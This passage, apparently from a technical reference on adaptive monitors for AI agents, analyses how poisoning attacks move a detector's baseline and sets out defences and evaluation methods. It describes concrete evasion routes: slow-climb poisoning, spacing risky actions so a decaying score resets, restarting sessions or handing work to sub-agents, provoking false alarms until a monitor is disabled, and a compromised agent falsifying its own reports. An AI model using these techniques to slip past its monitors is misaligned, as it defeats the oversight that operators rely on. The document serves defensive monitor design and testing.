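Some adaptive monitors learn only from steps that did not trigger an alarm, which keeps flagged steps out of the baseline. An attacker can still mislead a detector that learns this way, and *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how much data that takes.

Their detector stores the average of all the points it has learned from, called the centre, and raises an alarm for any point more than one radius away from it. The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful point, the target, that now lies outside this radius. The best strategy is to submit a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts the point and learns from it, which moves the centre and the edge slightly towards the target, and the attacker repeats the process.

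The number of points this takes depends on how many past points the detector keeps. If it started with *n* points and never discards any, each new point moves the centre less than the one before. After *i* attack points, the centre has moved at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii, so moving it by *D* radii takes at least *n*(*e*^*D* − 1) points. With a fixed window of *n* points, every attack point moves the centre by 1/*n* of a radius, so the attacker needs only *nD* points. The table shows the difference for *n* = 1,000.

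| Distance to move the centre | Points needed if the detector remembers everything | Points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

The fixed-window rule behind these figures is a moving average with a weight of 1/*n*, so the attack is the same slow climb, at the steepest slope that triggers no alarm. With λ = 0.05, *n* is 20, and the attack can move the baseline by three radii in 60 steps.

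Kloft and Laskov also looked at which old point the detector should drop when a new one arrives. Dropping the oldest point or a random one lets the attacker make the same steady progress. Dropping the point most similar to the new one should keep the memory varied, but in simulations with many dimensions it made the detector even easier for the attacker to move.

A detector with a long memory adapts slowly. After a harmless update, a detector with 100,000 points in memory needs another 100,000 to move halfway to the new level, while a moving average with *n* = 1,000 needs about 700. Either way, a detector that learns only from accepted points can't follow a large, sudden change, because it rejects every point after the change until someone resets it.

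Remembering everything also gives little protection when the target is close, as the first row of the table shows. Targets were usually close in Kloft and Laskov's tests on real web traffic. They trained a detector on ordinary requests, set its radius for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and found that 20 known exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the edge. In a separate test with a window of 250 requests, the attacker had to replace 2% to 35% of those requests.

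*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation from Purdue University, derives similar estimates of the minimum number of poisoned samples for three other common detectors.

### How far a minority can push

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. If ordinary data keep arriving as well, they pull the centre back. Let *v* be the attacker's share of the data. Each attack point pushes the centre outwards by 1/*n* of a radius, and each ordinary point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average, where *D* is the distance the centre has already moved. The two forces balance when *v* = (1 − *v*)·*D*, so the expected displacement never exceeds

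*v* / (1 − *v*).

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by about 0.05 radii. With 20%, the attacker can move it by 0.25 radii, with 50% by one radius, and with 75% by three. A longer window slows the attack but doesn't change how far the centre can eventually move.

The bound rests on several assumptions. The ordinary data must keep the same average as before the attack, so there is no innocent drift. The attacker's points must arrive at random among the ordinary ones, at a constant rate. The detector must also accept every ordinary point. Finally, the bound applies to the expected displacement, and a single attack can get further by luck, though less so with a long window. (The published paper prints the condition for a failed attack the wrong way round. An attack fails if its target is *farther* outside the edge than *v*/(1 − *v*) radii.)

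For agents, the source of the baseline's data matters most. If the baseline covers only the current session, a compromised agent supplies all the data, and the displacement has no bound. If 200 sessions share a baseline and one is compromised, *v* is 0.5% and the displacement is negligible. But a poisoned web page or a malicious skill can reach many sessions at once. If it reaches a third of them, the bound rises to half a radius.

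The assumption that the detector accepts every ordinary point fails once the centre has moved far enough, because ordinary points on the far side then fall outside the radius. These points trigger false alarms and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov base a defence on the false alarms. If the false alarm rate exceeds a limit, the detector returns to a saved safe state and stops learning. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the centre's displacement is at most 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector is assumed to accept every ordinary point.

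The theory predicted the results of the web traffic experiments well. For the exploit farthest from normal traffic, it predicted a critical share of 15.2%, and the simulated attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. For the closest exploit, the predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. Even 5% of a busy site's traffic can be hard for an attacker to produce, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a session produces its own data with no extra effort from the attacker.

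This defence doesn't transfer directly to most of the monitors described so far. They raise an alarm only when a score is too high, so an attacker who pushes the baseline upwards causes fewer false alarms, and a limit on false alarms never stops the updates. A better check replays the scores of known unsafe runs against each new baseline and rejects the update if the monitor catches fewer of them than before.

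### Retraining from week to week

A baseline that changes only once a week can't loosen within a single run, but a patient attacker can still move it. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector for traffic floods on a backbone network. The detector learns the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic and flags whatever doesn't fit them. Every week it relearns the patterns from the previous week's data, after removing anything it flagged.

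Before the planned flood, the attacker adds traffic along its route so that the detector comes to treat large swings there as normal. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link could increase the share of missed floods about tenfold, to 38%, by adding 10% to average traffic. That attacker is unrealistic, and the paper includes the case to find the limits of the method. A slower version, which adds a little traffic in the first week and more in each later week, needs far less extra traffic for the same effect. Retraining the detector from scratch every week does not stop it, because each week's training data contain whatever the previous week's detector let through.

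ANTIDOTE defends against poisoning by replacing the mean and variance, which a few extreme values can distort, with the median and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). It uses these two measures both to find patterns and to set its threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the new detector, and that without poisoning it performed about as well as the original. However, the attacks were designed to exploit the original detector's reliance on variance, so an attacker who knows that the new one uses the median might do better. The slow attack also had to run on simulated traffic, because the real network changed too much over six months for the original detector to work reliably from one week to the next.

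A median is easy to add to an agent monitor, but it helps only while the attacker supplies less than half of the data. If three of the last ten scores are 0.90 and the rest are 0.20, the mean is 0.41 and the median stays at 0.20. In the token-hunting example, where six of the last ten calls failed, the mean rose to 0.44, but the median would have risen to 0.60. A median can therefore be worse than a mean over one session's recent steps, but it is better over many sessions.

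### Alarms provoked on purpose

An attacker may also want the monitor to be too strict. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, distinguish between attacks on a detector's training that hide harmful activity and those that disrupt its legitimate users. A risk score is more vulnerable to disruptive attacks, because suspicious events make the monitor stricter even if the agent handled them correctly.

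The monitor described earlier adds 3 points when an agent opens a page with planted instructions, blocks uploads at 6 points and pauses the session at 9. With a half-life of five steps, four such pages in a row bring the score to 3.0, 5.6, 7.9 and 9.9. The monitor therefore blocks uploads after the third page and pauses the session after the fourth, even if the agent ignored every instruction. The same thing can happen without an attacker if a user asks the agent to summarise articles about prompt injection.

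The score goes wrong here because it counts repeated events as independent evidence. Once an agent has opened one poisoned page on a site, opening a second provides little more evidence about the agent. A designer can cap the points from things the agent has only *read* at, say, 5, so that reading alone triggers only warnings. If the agent then searches for tokens, its own action adds 3 points, which can bring the score to 8, where the monitor blocks uploads.

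Kloft and Laskov mention that an attacker can also provoke so many false alarms with junk that the operator switches the detector off. With adaptive conformal inference, provoked false alarms can disable the monitor even if the operator leaves it on. At a target false-alarm rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01, six false alarms in a row would keep it from raising alarms for at least the next 14 safe steps.

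### Hard limits on the threshold

The simplest safeguard is to give the threshold a ceiling and a floor that recent evidence can't move. In the token-hunting example, a ceiling of 0.85 on the adaptive baseline's threshold would have stopped the agent from sending a token to an outside address, which scored 0.90. A floor of 0.62 on the risk score's threshold would have let the harmless retries pass, since they scored 0.60, and still triggered an alarm at the search for tokens, which scored 0.65.

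Those two limits were chosen in hindsight. In practice, an operator can set the ceiling below the scores of stored runs that the monitor must never let through, and the floor at the threshold where past safe runs would have produced as many false alarms as the reviewers can handle. With this ceiling, the monitor is never more lenient than one whose threshold is fixed there. If a harmless update pushes ordinary scores above the ceiling, the monitor keeps raising false alarms until someone intervenes, but these are annoying rather than easy to overlook.

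A test on industrial systems supports both a hard limit and a stricter threshold. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) attacked a neural network that learns normal sensor readings and keeps retraining on data that raised no alarm. The network's last layer can produce values only within a fixed range, so even an attacker with unlimited time could not make the network accept readings far outside that range.

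Halving the threshold on the prediction error, from 0.2 to 0.1, forced the attacker to supply more poisoned data and caused many attacks to fail. Kloft and Laskov's analysis suggests that this is because each accepted point moves the centre by a fraction of the radius, so a smaller radius means smaller steps. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on their data without causing false alarms, but few agent monitors are likely to be able to lower their thresholds that much without causing them.

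### A baseline that stays frozen

A monitor can't measure how far its moving baseline has drifted from that baseline alone, so it also needs a fixed one. The table compares several designs on two smooth climbs, measured in standard deviations. The moving average has a weight of 0.05, the single-step limits are three standard deviations, and the CUSUMs use *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Monitor | First alarm, climb of 0.14 per step | First alarm, climb of 0.02 per step |
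|---|---|---|
| Moving average | never | never |
| Moving average, threshold capped at 5 | step 36 | step 251 |
| CUSUM of deviations from the moving average | step 14 | never |
| Frozen average | step 22 | step 151 |
| CUSUM of deviations from the frozen average | step 12 | step 47 |

The frozen CUSUM is fastest on both climbs, but it would also keep raising alarms after every harmless update, much as Leong's frozen reference raised extra false alarms on mixed traffic. One way to use both frozen and adaptive baselines is to judge single steps with the adaptive threshold and use the frozen baseline to trigger a human review when the adaptive one has moved by, say, one standard deviation in total. Limiting each change to the baseline would not be enough, because a baseline allowed to move half a standard deviation a week can move three in six weeks.

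The frozen baseline eventually needs replacing, and replacing it automatically brings the old problem back. Many drift detectors start collecting recent data at the first signs of a change, and once the change looks real, they automatically replace the old model with one trained on those data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that existing detectors can't tell a real change from one that an attacker has staged. A staged change can make the system adapt when it shouldn't, or slow its adaptation to a real one. A person should therefore check what changed, such as a new model or tool, and replay the stored unsafe runs before approving a new baseline.

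Combining two detectors with memories of different lengths can also make poisoning harder. Kravchik and colleagues ran two networks in parallel, one with a window of 2 time steps and the other with 22, and raised an alarm if either detected a problem. For a medium-sized attack on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against the first network alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against both together. The original training set was only the size of 10 such samples. For a slightly smaller attack, the attacker needed 5, 3 and 12 samples respectively. Using two detectors also increases the chance of a false alarm, so each needs a somewhat higher threshold.

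### Loosening slowly and tightening quickly

An attacker who wants to evade the monitor has to loosen it first, so a designer can make it slow to loosen. For example, the moving average can use a weight of 0.005 for scores above it and 0.05 for scores below it. The baseline then rises ten times more slowly than before but still drops quickly when scores fall.

This change also makes the average settle below the true mean, because ordinary low scores now move it more than ordinary high ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average ends up about 0.9 standard deviations too low. A limit set three standard deviations above this baseline is then only 2.1 above the mean, which raises the false alarm rate from about 0.1% to 1.8%. The designer has to raise the limit to 3.9 to compensate. Even with the higher limit, the steepest smooth climb that escapes detection falls from 0.15 to about 0.02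 standard deviations per step.

Tightening the threshold quickly helps an attacker who wants to disrupt the agent's work, because a run of unusually low-scoring steps lowers the baseline and makes ordinary steps look suspicious. A floor on the threshold limits this damage. Tightening quickly and loosening slowly is probably worthwhile when a false alarm causes only a retry, but adjusting slowly in both directions may be safer when a false alarm would stop an agent in a hospital or factory.

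*RATION* does the opposite and loosens a behavioural threshold after each intervention, a rule that should not apply to anything irreversible.

### Budgets that never refill

If the monitor's risk score decays over time, an attacker can keep it low by spacing out risky actions. A budget that does not refill, such as at most four risky actions per session, makes spacing them out useless and lets the operator know the worst case in advance.

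Such a budget can be simple. In Marín and Chaudhary's example of five $4,800 transfers, a total limit of $10,000 for any new account would have stopped the third transfer, after $9,600 had been sent, without using an anomaly score.

Legitimate work also uses up a budget, especially in long sessions. Budgets that never refill therefore suit actions that are rare in safe runs or impossible to undo, such as making payments, deleting data, messaging strangers and creating credentials. Routine errors can instead add to a score that decays over time.

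The same idea works for the threshold. An operator can let the adaptive baseline raise it by a total of 0.10, after which only a person can approve more. The limit must be tied to something the agent can't replace. A per-session limit does little if the agent can open a new session, so a spending limit should be tied to the account and a deletion limit to the database.

### What the agent can write and what it can add

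An agent that can edit the monitor's files can change what it remembers directly, without using any of these methods. The counters, baselines and thresholds therefore belong where the agent's account cannot write. The monitor should also compute its inputs from the records of the software that carries out the tool calls, because a compromised agent could falsify its own reports of what happened.

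But write protection doesn't prevent poisoning. Kloft and Laskov's attacker only adds new data, without editing the detector's memory, and an agent adds new data every time it acts. So the operator must also control which data the monitor may learn from, and when.

Kloft and Laskov suggest delaying learning by holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. For an agent monitor, the delay also gives people time to report a bad run before it becomes part of the baseline. Another option is to clean the data before learning from it, by training several small detectors on different slices of the past data and discarding anything that at least one of them flags. This can filter out a small amount of accidental contamination, but an attacker who knows the detectors can look for data that all of them accept.

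Some poisoned data will probably get through anyway, so the operator needs a way to undo the damage. If the monitor logs every event that changed its context state, the operator can restore a copy from before the attack and recompute the later changes without the affected sessions. A monitor that stores only the current average can't do this, because the average doesn't show which sessions changed it.

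## Testing an adaptive monitor against a fixed one

An adaptive monitor's context state needs safeguards, saved copies and people to approve new baselines. A fixed threshold needs much less of this, so an adaptive monitor is worth the extra work only if it does better on the operator's own runs. That comparison is easy to get wrong because two monitors usually differ in more than their thresholds.

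### A matched comparison

1. Give both monitors the same anomaly score.
2. Split the recorded runs by date, with older runs for tuning and later ones for testing. Keep all the steps of a run on the same side of the split, and keep the test runs in their original order.
3. Tune both monitors on the same older runs, then lock every setting except the one that controls strictness.
4. Adjust that setting until both monitors have the same false alarm rate on the test runs.
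5. Compare detection rate, precision and delay.

The split by date matters because shuffling the runs first would put examples of every tool update and new task into the tuning data. The test would then include no changes that the fixed monitor hadn't already been tuned on, leaving the adaptive monitor nothing to adapt to.

Giving both monitors the same tolerance is not enough for step 4, because one may use up much more of it than the other, as the HotpotQA test of E-valuator showed. Hong had a similar problem with the simulated robot on which false alarms were common. The detectors seemed to differ in sensitivity, but after a correction for false alarms, they all began to detect drift at about 0.002 per step. Matching the monitors' false alarm rates on the test runs uses those runs' labels, so the rates may differ in deployment. Comparing the monitors at several false alarm rates also helps,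 since the one that is better at 5% may be worse at 1%.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this procedure, using robots controlled by a vision-language-action model. The adaptive monitor refits the last layer of its scoring network after each run, using whether the run succeeded, while the frozen version keeps the original layer. Both use the same features and the same rule for moving the threshold, so the study tests an adaptive score, not an adaptive threshold. The researchers locked all settings before running the five simulated test suites. The adaptive version ranked failures better on four of the five. On the main suite, its AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.707 for the frozen version, and the 95% interval for the difference just reached zero.

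An average delay leaves out the runs a monitor missed, so a better measure is the share of unsafe runs caught by a certain point, such as the first harmful action. The choice of point also matters, because failed runs can last longer than successful ones. In the robot simulations, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so on one suite a clock alone would have caught every failure with about 10% false alarms. Jadhav and colleagues therefore ranked runs using only scores from before the time at which the task's shortest successful run ended, when a clock does no better than chance.

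### Where better precision comes from

Suppose the test set has 10,000 runs, of which 100 are unsafe. The fixed monitor catches 70 of the unsafe runs and raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, or 5%. The table compares the fixed monitor with two possible adaptive monitors.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| Adaptive, with as many false alarms | 85 | 495 | 15% |
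| Adaptive, with as many catches | 70 | 198 | 26% |

With 495 false alarms, even a monitor that caught all 100 unsafe runs would have a precision of only 17%. When unsafe runs are rare, most alarms are false, so precision is roughly the number of catches divided by the number of false alarms. The fixed monitor already catches 70 of the 100 unsafe runs, so better detection can raise that ratio by a factor of 1.4 at most, while cutting false alarms can raise it by a factor of ten or more.

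The monitor with the highest precision raises 297 fewer false alarms than the other adaptive monitor but misses 15 more unsafe runs. If missing one unsafe run is worse than about 20 false alarms, the other monitor, with 15% precision, is the better choice.

### How many runs the test needs

If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* safe runs, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *f* is close to 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 safe runs with no false alarms, and showing it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

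Those numbers are minimums. A single false alarm raises the required number of runs from 300 to about 475. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% meets the 1% limit, but it would usually fail the 300-run test because it has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

Unsafe runs are harder to collect. If the fixed monitor catches 70 of 100 and the adaptive one catches 85, the 95% intervals for their detection rates are about 60% to 78% and 77% to 91%. These intervals overlap, but since both monitors scored the same runs, the operator can compare them using only the runs on which they disagree. If the adaptive monitor caught 20 runs that the fixed one missed, and missed 5 that the fixed one caught, two equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven only 0.4% of the time. With 20 unsafe runs and the same proportions, the split would be 4 to 1, and equally good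 monitors would produce one at least that uneven 38% of the time.

If one run in 10,000 is unsafe, it takes about a million ordinary runs to collect 100 unsafe ones. It is more practical to measure the false alarm rate on ordinary runs and the detection rate on runs with injected failures, then calculate precision from those two rates and an estimate of the base rate. But injected failures may be easier to catch than natural ones, as they were in Dubey's tests.

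All of these numbers count runs, not steps. The steps within a run depend on each other, so 300 quiet steps from one run give far less evidence than one quiet step from each of 300 runs. Jadhav and colleagues resampled whole runs to calculate their intervals. If the monitor's memory carries over from one run to the next, its alarms on different runs are also related, so the operator should repeat the test on several separate streams, such as different groups of users.

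A threshold that adjusts after every alarm causes the opposite problem. Each alarm makes the next one less likely, so the alarm rate varies less than it would if alarms were independent. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) found that the usual formula overstated this variation about fivefold over 3,200 steps. An operator relying on error bars that wide may dismiss a real rise in the alarm rate as noise.

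### What recorded runs cannot show

Recorded runs give a fair test of a monitor that only watches. But if a monitor blocks an action, the agent does something else next, and the recording shows only what happened without the block.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much a recording can still settle. They replay each run up to the first step at which the new monitor would decide differently from the old one. There are three possible results:

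- The monitors never differ, so the recorded outcome stands.
- The new monitor ends the run. The recording shows any harm up to that point, and the operator decides how to value the unfinished task.
- The new monitor refuses the action but lets the agent continue. The recording can't show what the agent would have done next.

In the token-hunting example, the agent might respond to a refusal by asking the user for access, giving up, or looking for tokens elsewhere.

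The log has to record when any harm happened, even if the new monitor would have ended the run. A monitor that stops a run at its third step can prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, leaving out this timing raised the highest harm rate consistent with the data by up to 2.5 times.

The experiments used an agent with a command line in a sandbox. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether either of two refuse-and-retry monitors was acceptable. The researchers then restored the sandbox to its saved state at each blocked call and reran the agent from there. This led to the same decisions as live tests of the two monitors. With the log already available, it took half as many agent calls as the smallest live test that could reach those decisions.

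Such a rerun has to reproduce everything that affects the agent. Predictions were wrong when agents shared a workspace but the test started from a clean one, and when the live agent's prompt mentioned the monitor.

A context state makes replay harder because it can depend on the monitor's own interventions. For example, *RATION* loosens a behavioural threshold each time it intervenes. After the first intervention in a recorded run, the agent's calls are unknown, so the later thresholds are too. A monitor that learns from outcomes has a similar problem because it can't observe whether a run it stopped would have failed.

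An adaptive baseline may also be more lenient than the monitor that was running when the log was made. If the old monitor blocked a call, the log contains no record of what would have happened if the call had gone through. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording runs under the most permissive monitor that is safe to use, then replaying that log through stricter ones.

A sensible order is to run the adaptive monitor silently alongside the fixed one, rerun in a sandbox the steps it would have blocked, and then assign it a random share of live runs. The live stage should compare the two monitors on actual harm and completed tasks. Detection rates are hard to interpret at that stage because a successful block can make an unsafe run look safe.

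### Is the memory responsible for the gain?

An adaptive monitor can win for reasons unrelated to its memory. Three changes to the context state help to find out, provided that the operator readjusts each altered monitor to the same false alarm rate:

- *Remove it.* This shows whether the memory helps at all.
- *Freeze it* at its value at the end of tuning. If the monitor does just as well, the gain came from a better starting point and not from adapting.
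- *Shuffle its history.* Reordering a run's earlier steps shows whether the timing of the evidence matters. Replacing the state with one from another run at the same step number shows whether it only measures how long the run has lasted.

Without the readjustment, the results are ambiguous. When Wang and colleagues removed ClawSentry's memory of denied actions, more attacks succeeded but the agent also completed more tasks, so the monitor may simply have become more lenient.

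Jadhav and colleagues tried several such changes. On recorded runs of real robot arms, a version that never updated after its first fit had an AUROC 0.13 lower than the adaptive one. Resetting the learned layer at each change of conditions also lowered the AUROC, even when the monitor was given the exact time of the change. Removing the decay of old evidence changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. The benefit therefore came from collecting outcomes, not from discounting old ones.

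They also changed which runs could move the threshold. When only successful runs could move it, the monitor caught 94% of failures by the end of the run, with 8% false alarms, on the simulated suite they had used for development. When every run could move it, correct alarms on failed runs also raised the threshold. False alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures.

### Stress tests

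The test runs may happen to contain no drift, outage or restart, so the operator has to add them.

To test a slow ramp, the operator raises the anomaly score a little more at every step, tries several slopes, and inserts known unsafe steps to see whether they still trigger alarms. The alarm rate alone reveals little. Suppose a threshold adjusts after each step to keep the alarm rate at 5%, with a step size of 0.02. Atarmla proves that, if the ordinary variation in scores is independent from step to step, a lasting rise of 0.30 causes about 0.30/0.02 = 15 extra alarms in total, however long the fault lasts. A ramp of 0.0004 per step raises the alarm rate by 0.0004/0.02 = 0.02, from 5% to 7%, and the rate stays there while the scores climb by 0.40 every 1,000 steps.

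The ramp test should also include harmless drift, because tolerating it limits what any monitor can detect. Atarmla shows that a monitor that has to accept harmless drift up to a certain speed can't reliably detect a fault that drifts at up to twice that speed. In the worst case, harmless drift in the opposite direction cancels half of the fault's drift, and the remaining drift looks harmless. Detecting such a fault requires information outside the score, such as a record of what the agent changed.

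To test a monitor on a burst of harmless errors, the operator makes the tools fail temporarily in otherwise safe runs, then counts the false alarms and the steps until the threshold returns to normal. A second version of the test adds an unsafe action right after the burst, when an adaptive baseline is most likely to miss it.

A restart test stops the monitor halfway through an attack and starts it again. If the risk score returns to zero, the attacker can begin again with a clean record. Opening a new session or handing the work to a sub-agent tests the same weakness.

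To test how a monitor handles a new model version, the operator switches models without resetting the monitor and reports the results by the number of runs since the switch. In the first ten runs after the real robots changed task or control model, Jadhav and colleagues' adaptive and frozen monitors both had an AUROC of 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the adaptive monitor's AUROC was 0.71 and the frozen monitor's was 0.51. The operator also needs a stream in which nothing changes, because an adaptive monitor can do worse than a frozen one there. Before any switch, the adaptive monitor's AUROC was 0.56 and the frozen monitor's was 0.62.

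Finally, someone who knows the update rule should try to exploit it, for example by escalating gradually or by spacing out risky actions so the score decays between them.

### How published studies compare

The table shows how far the main studies in this reference meet these conditions. None of them combined matched false alarm rates, live agents and a test of manipulation, which here means an attack on the monitor's own memory or threshold rather than on the agent.

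| Study | False alarm rates matched? | Live agents? | Manipulation tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jadhav and colleagues | Same target, in simulation | No, recorded robot runs | No, drift only |
| Dubey | Same tolerance | Recorded for detection, live for repair | No result reported |
| *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* | Same tolerances | No, recorded text | No |
| Hong | Corrected afterwards on one robot | Simulated robots | No, drift only |
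| *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* | No, but one comparison at equal detection | No, mainly simulated event streams | No |
| *RATION* | No | Yes | Attacks on the agent |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Attacks on the agent |
| Li | No | No, scripted cases | Attacks on the agent |
| Kloft and Laskov | Only one detector | No, web traffic | Yes |
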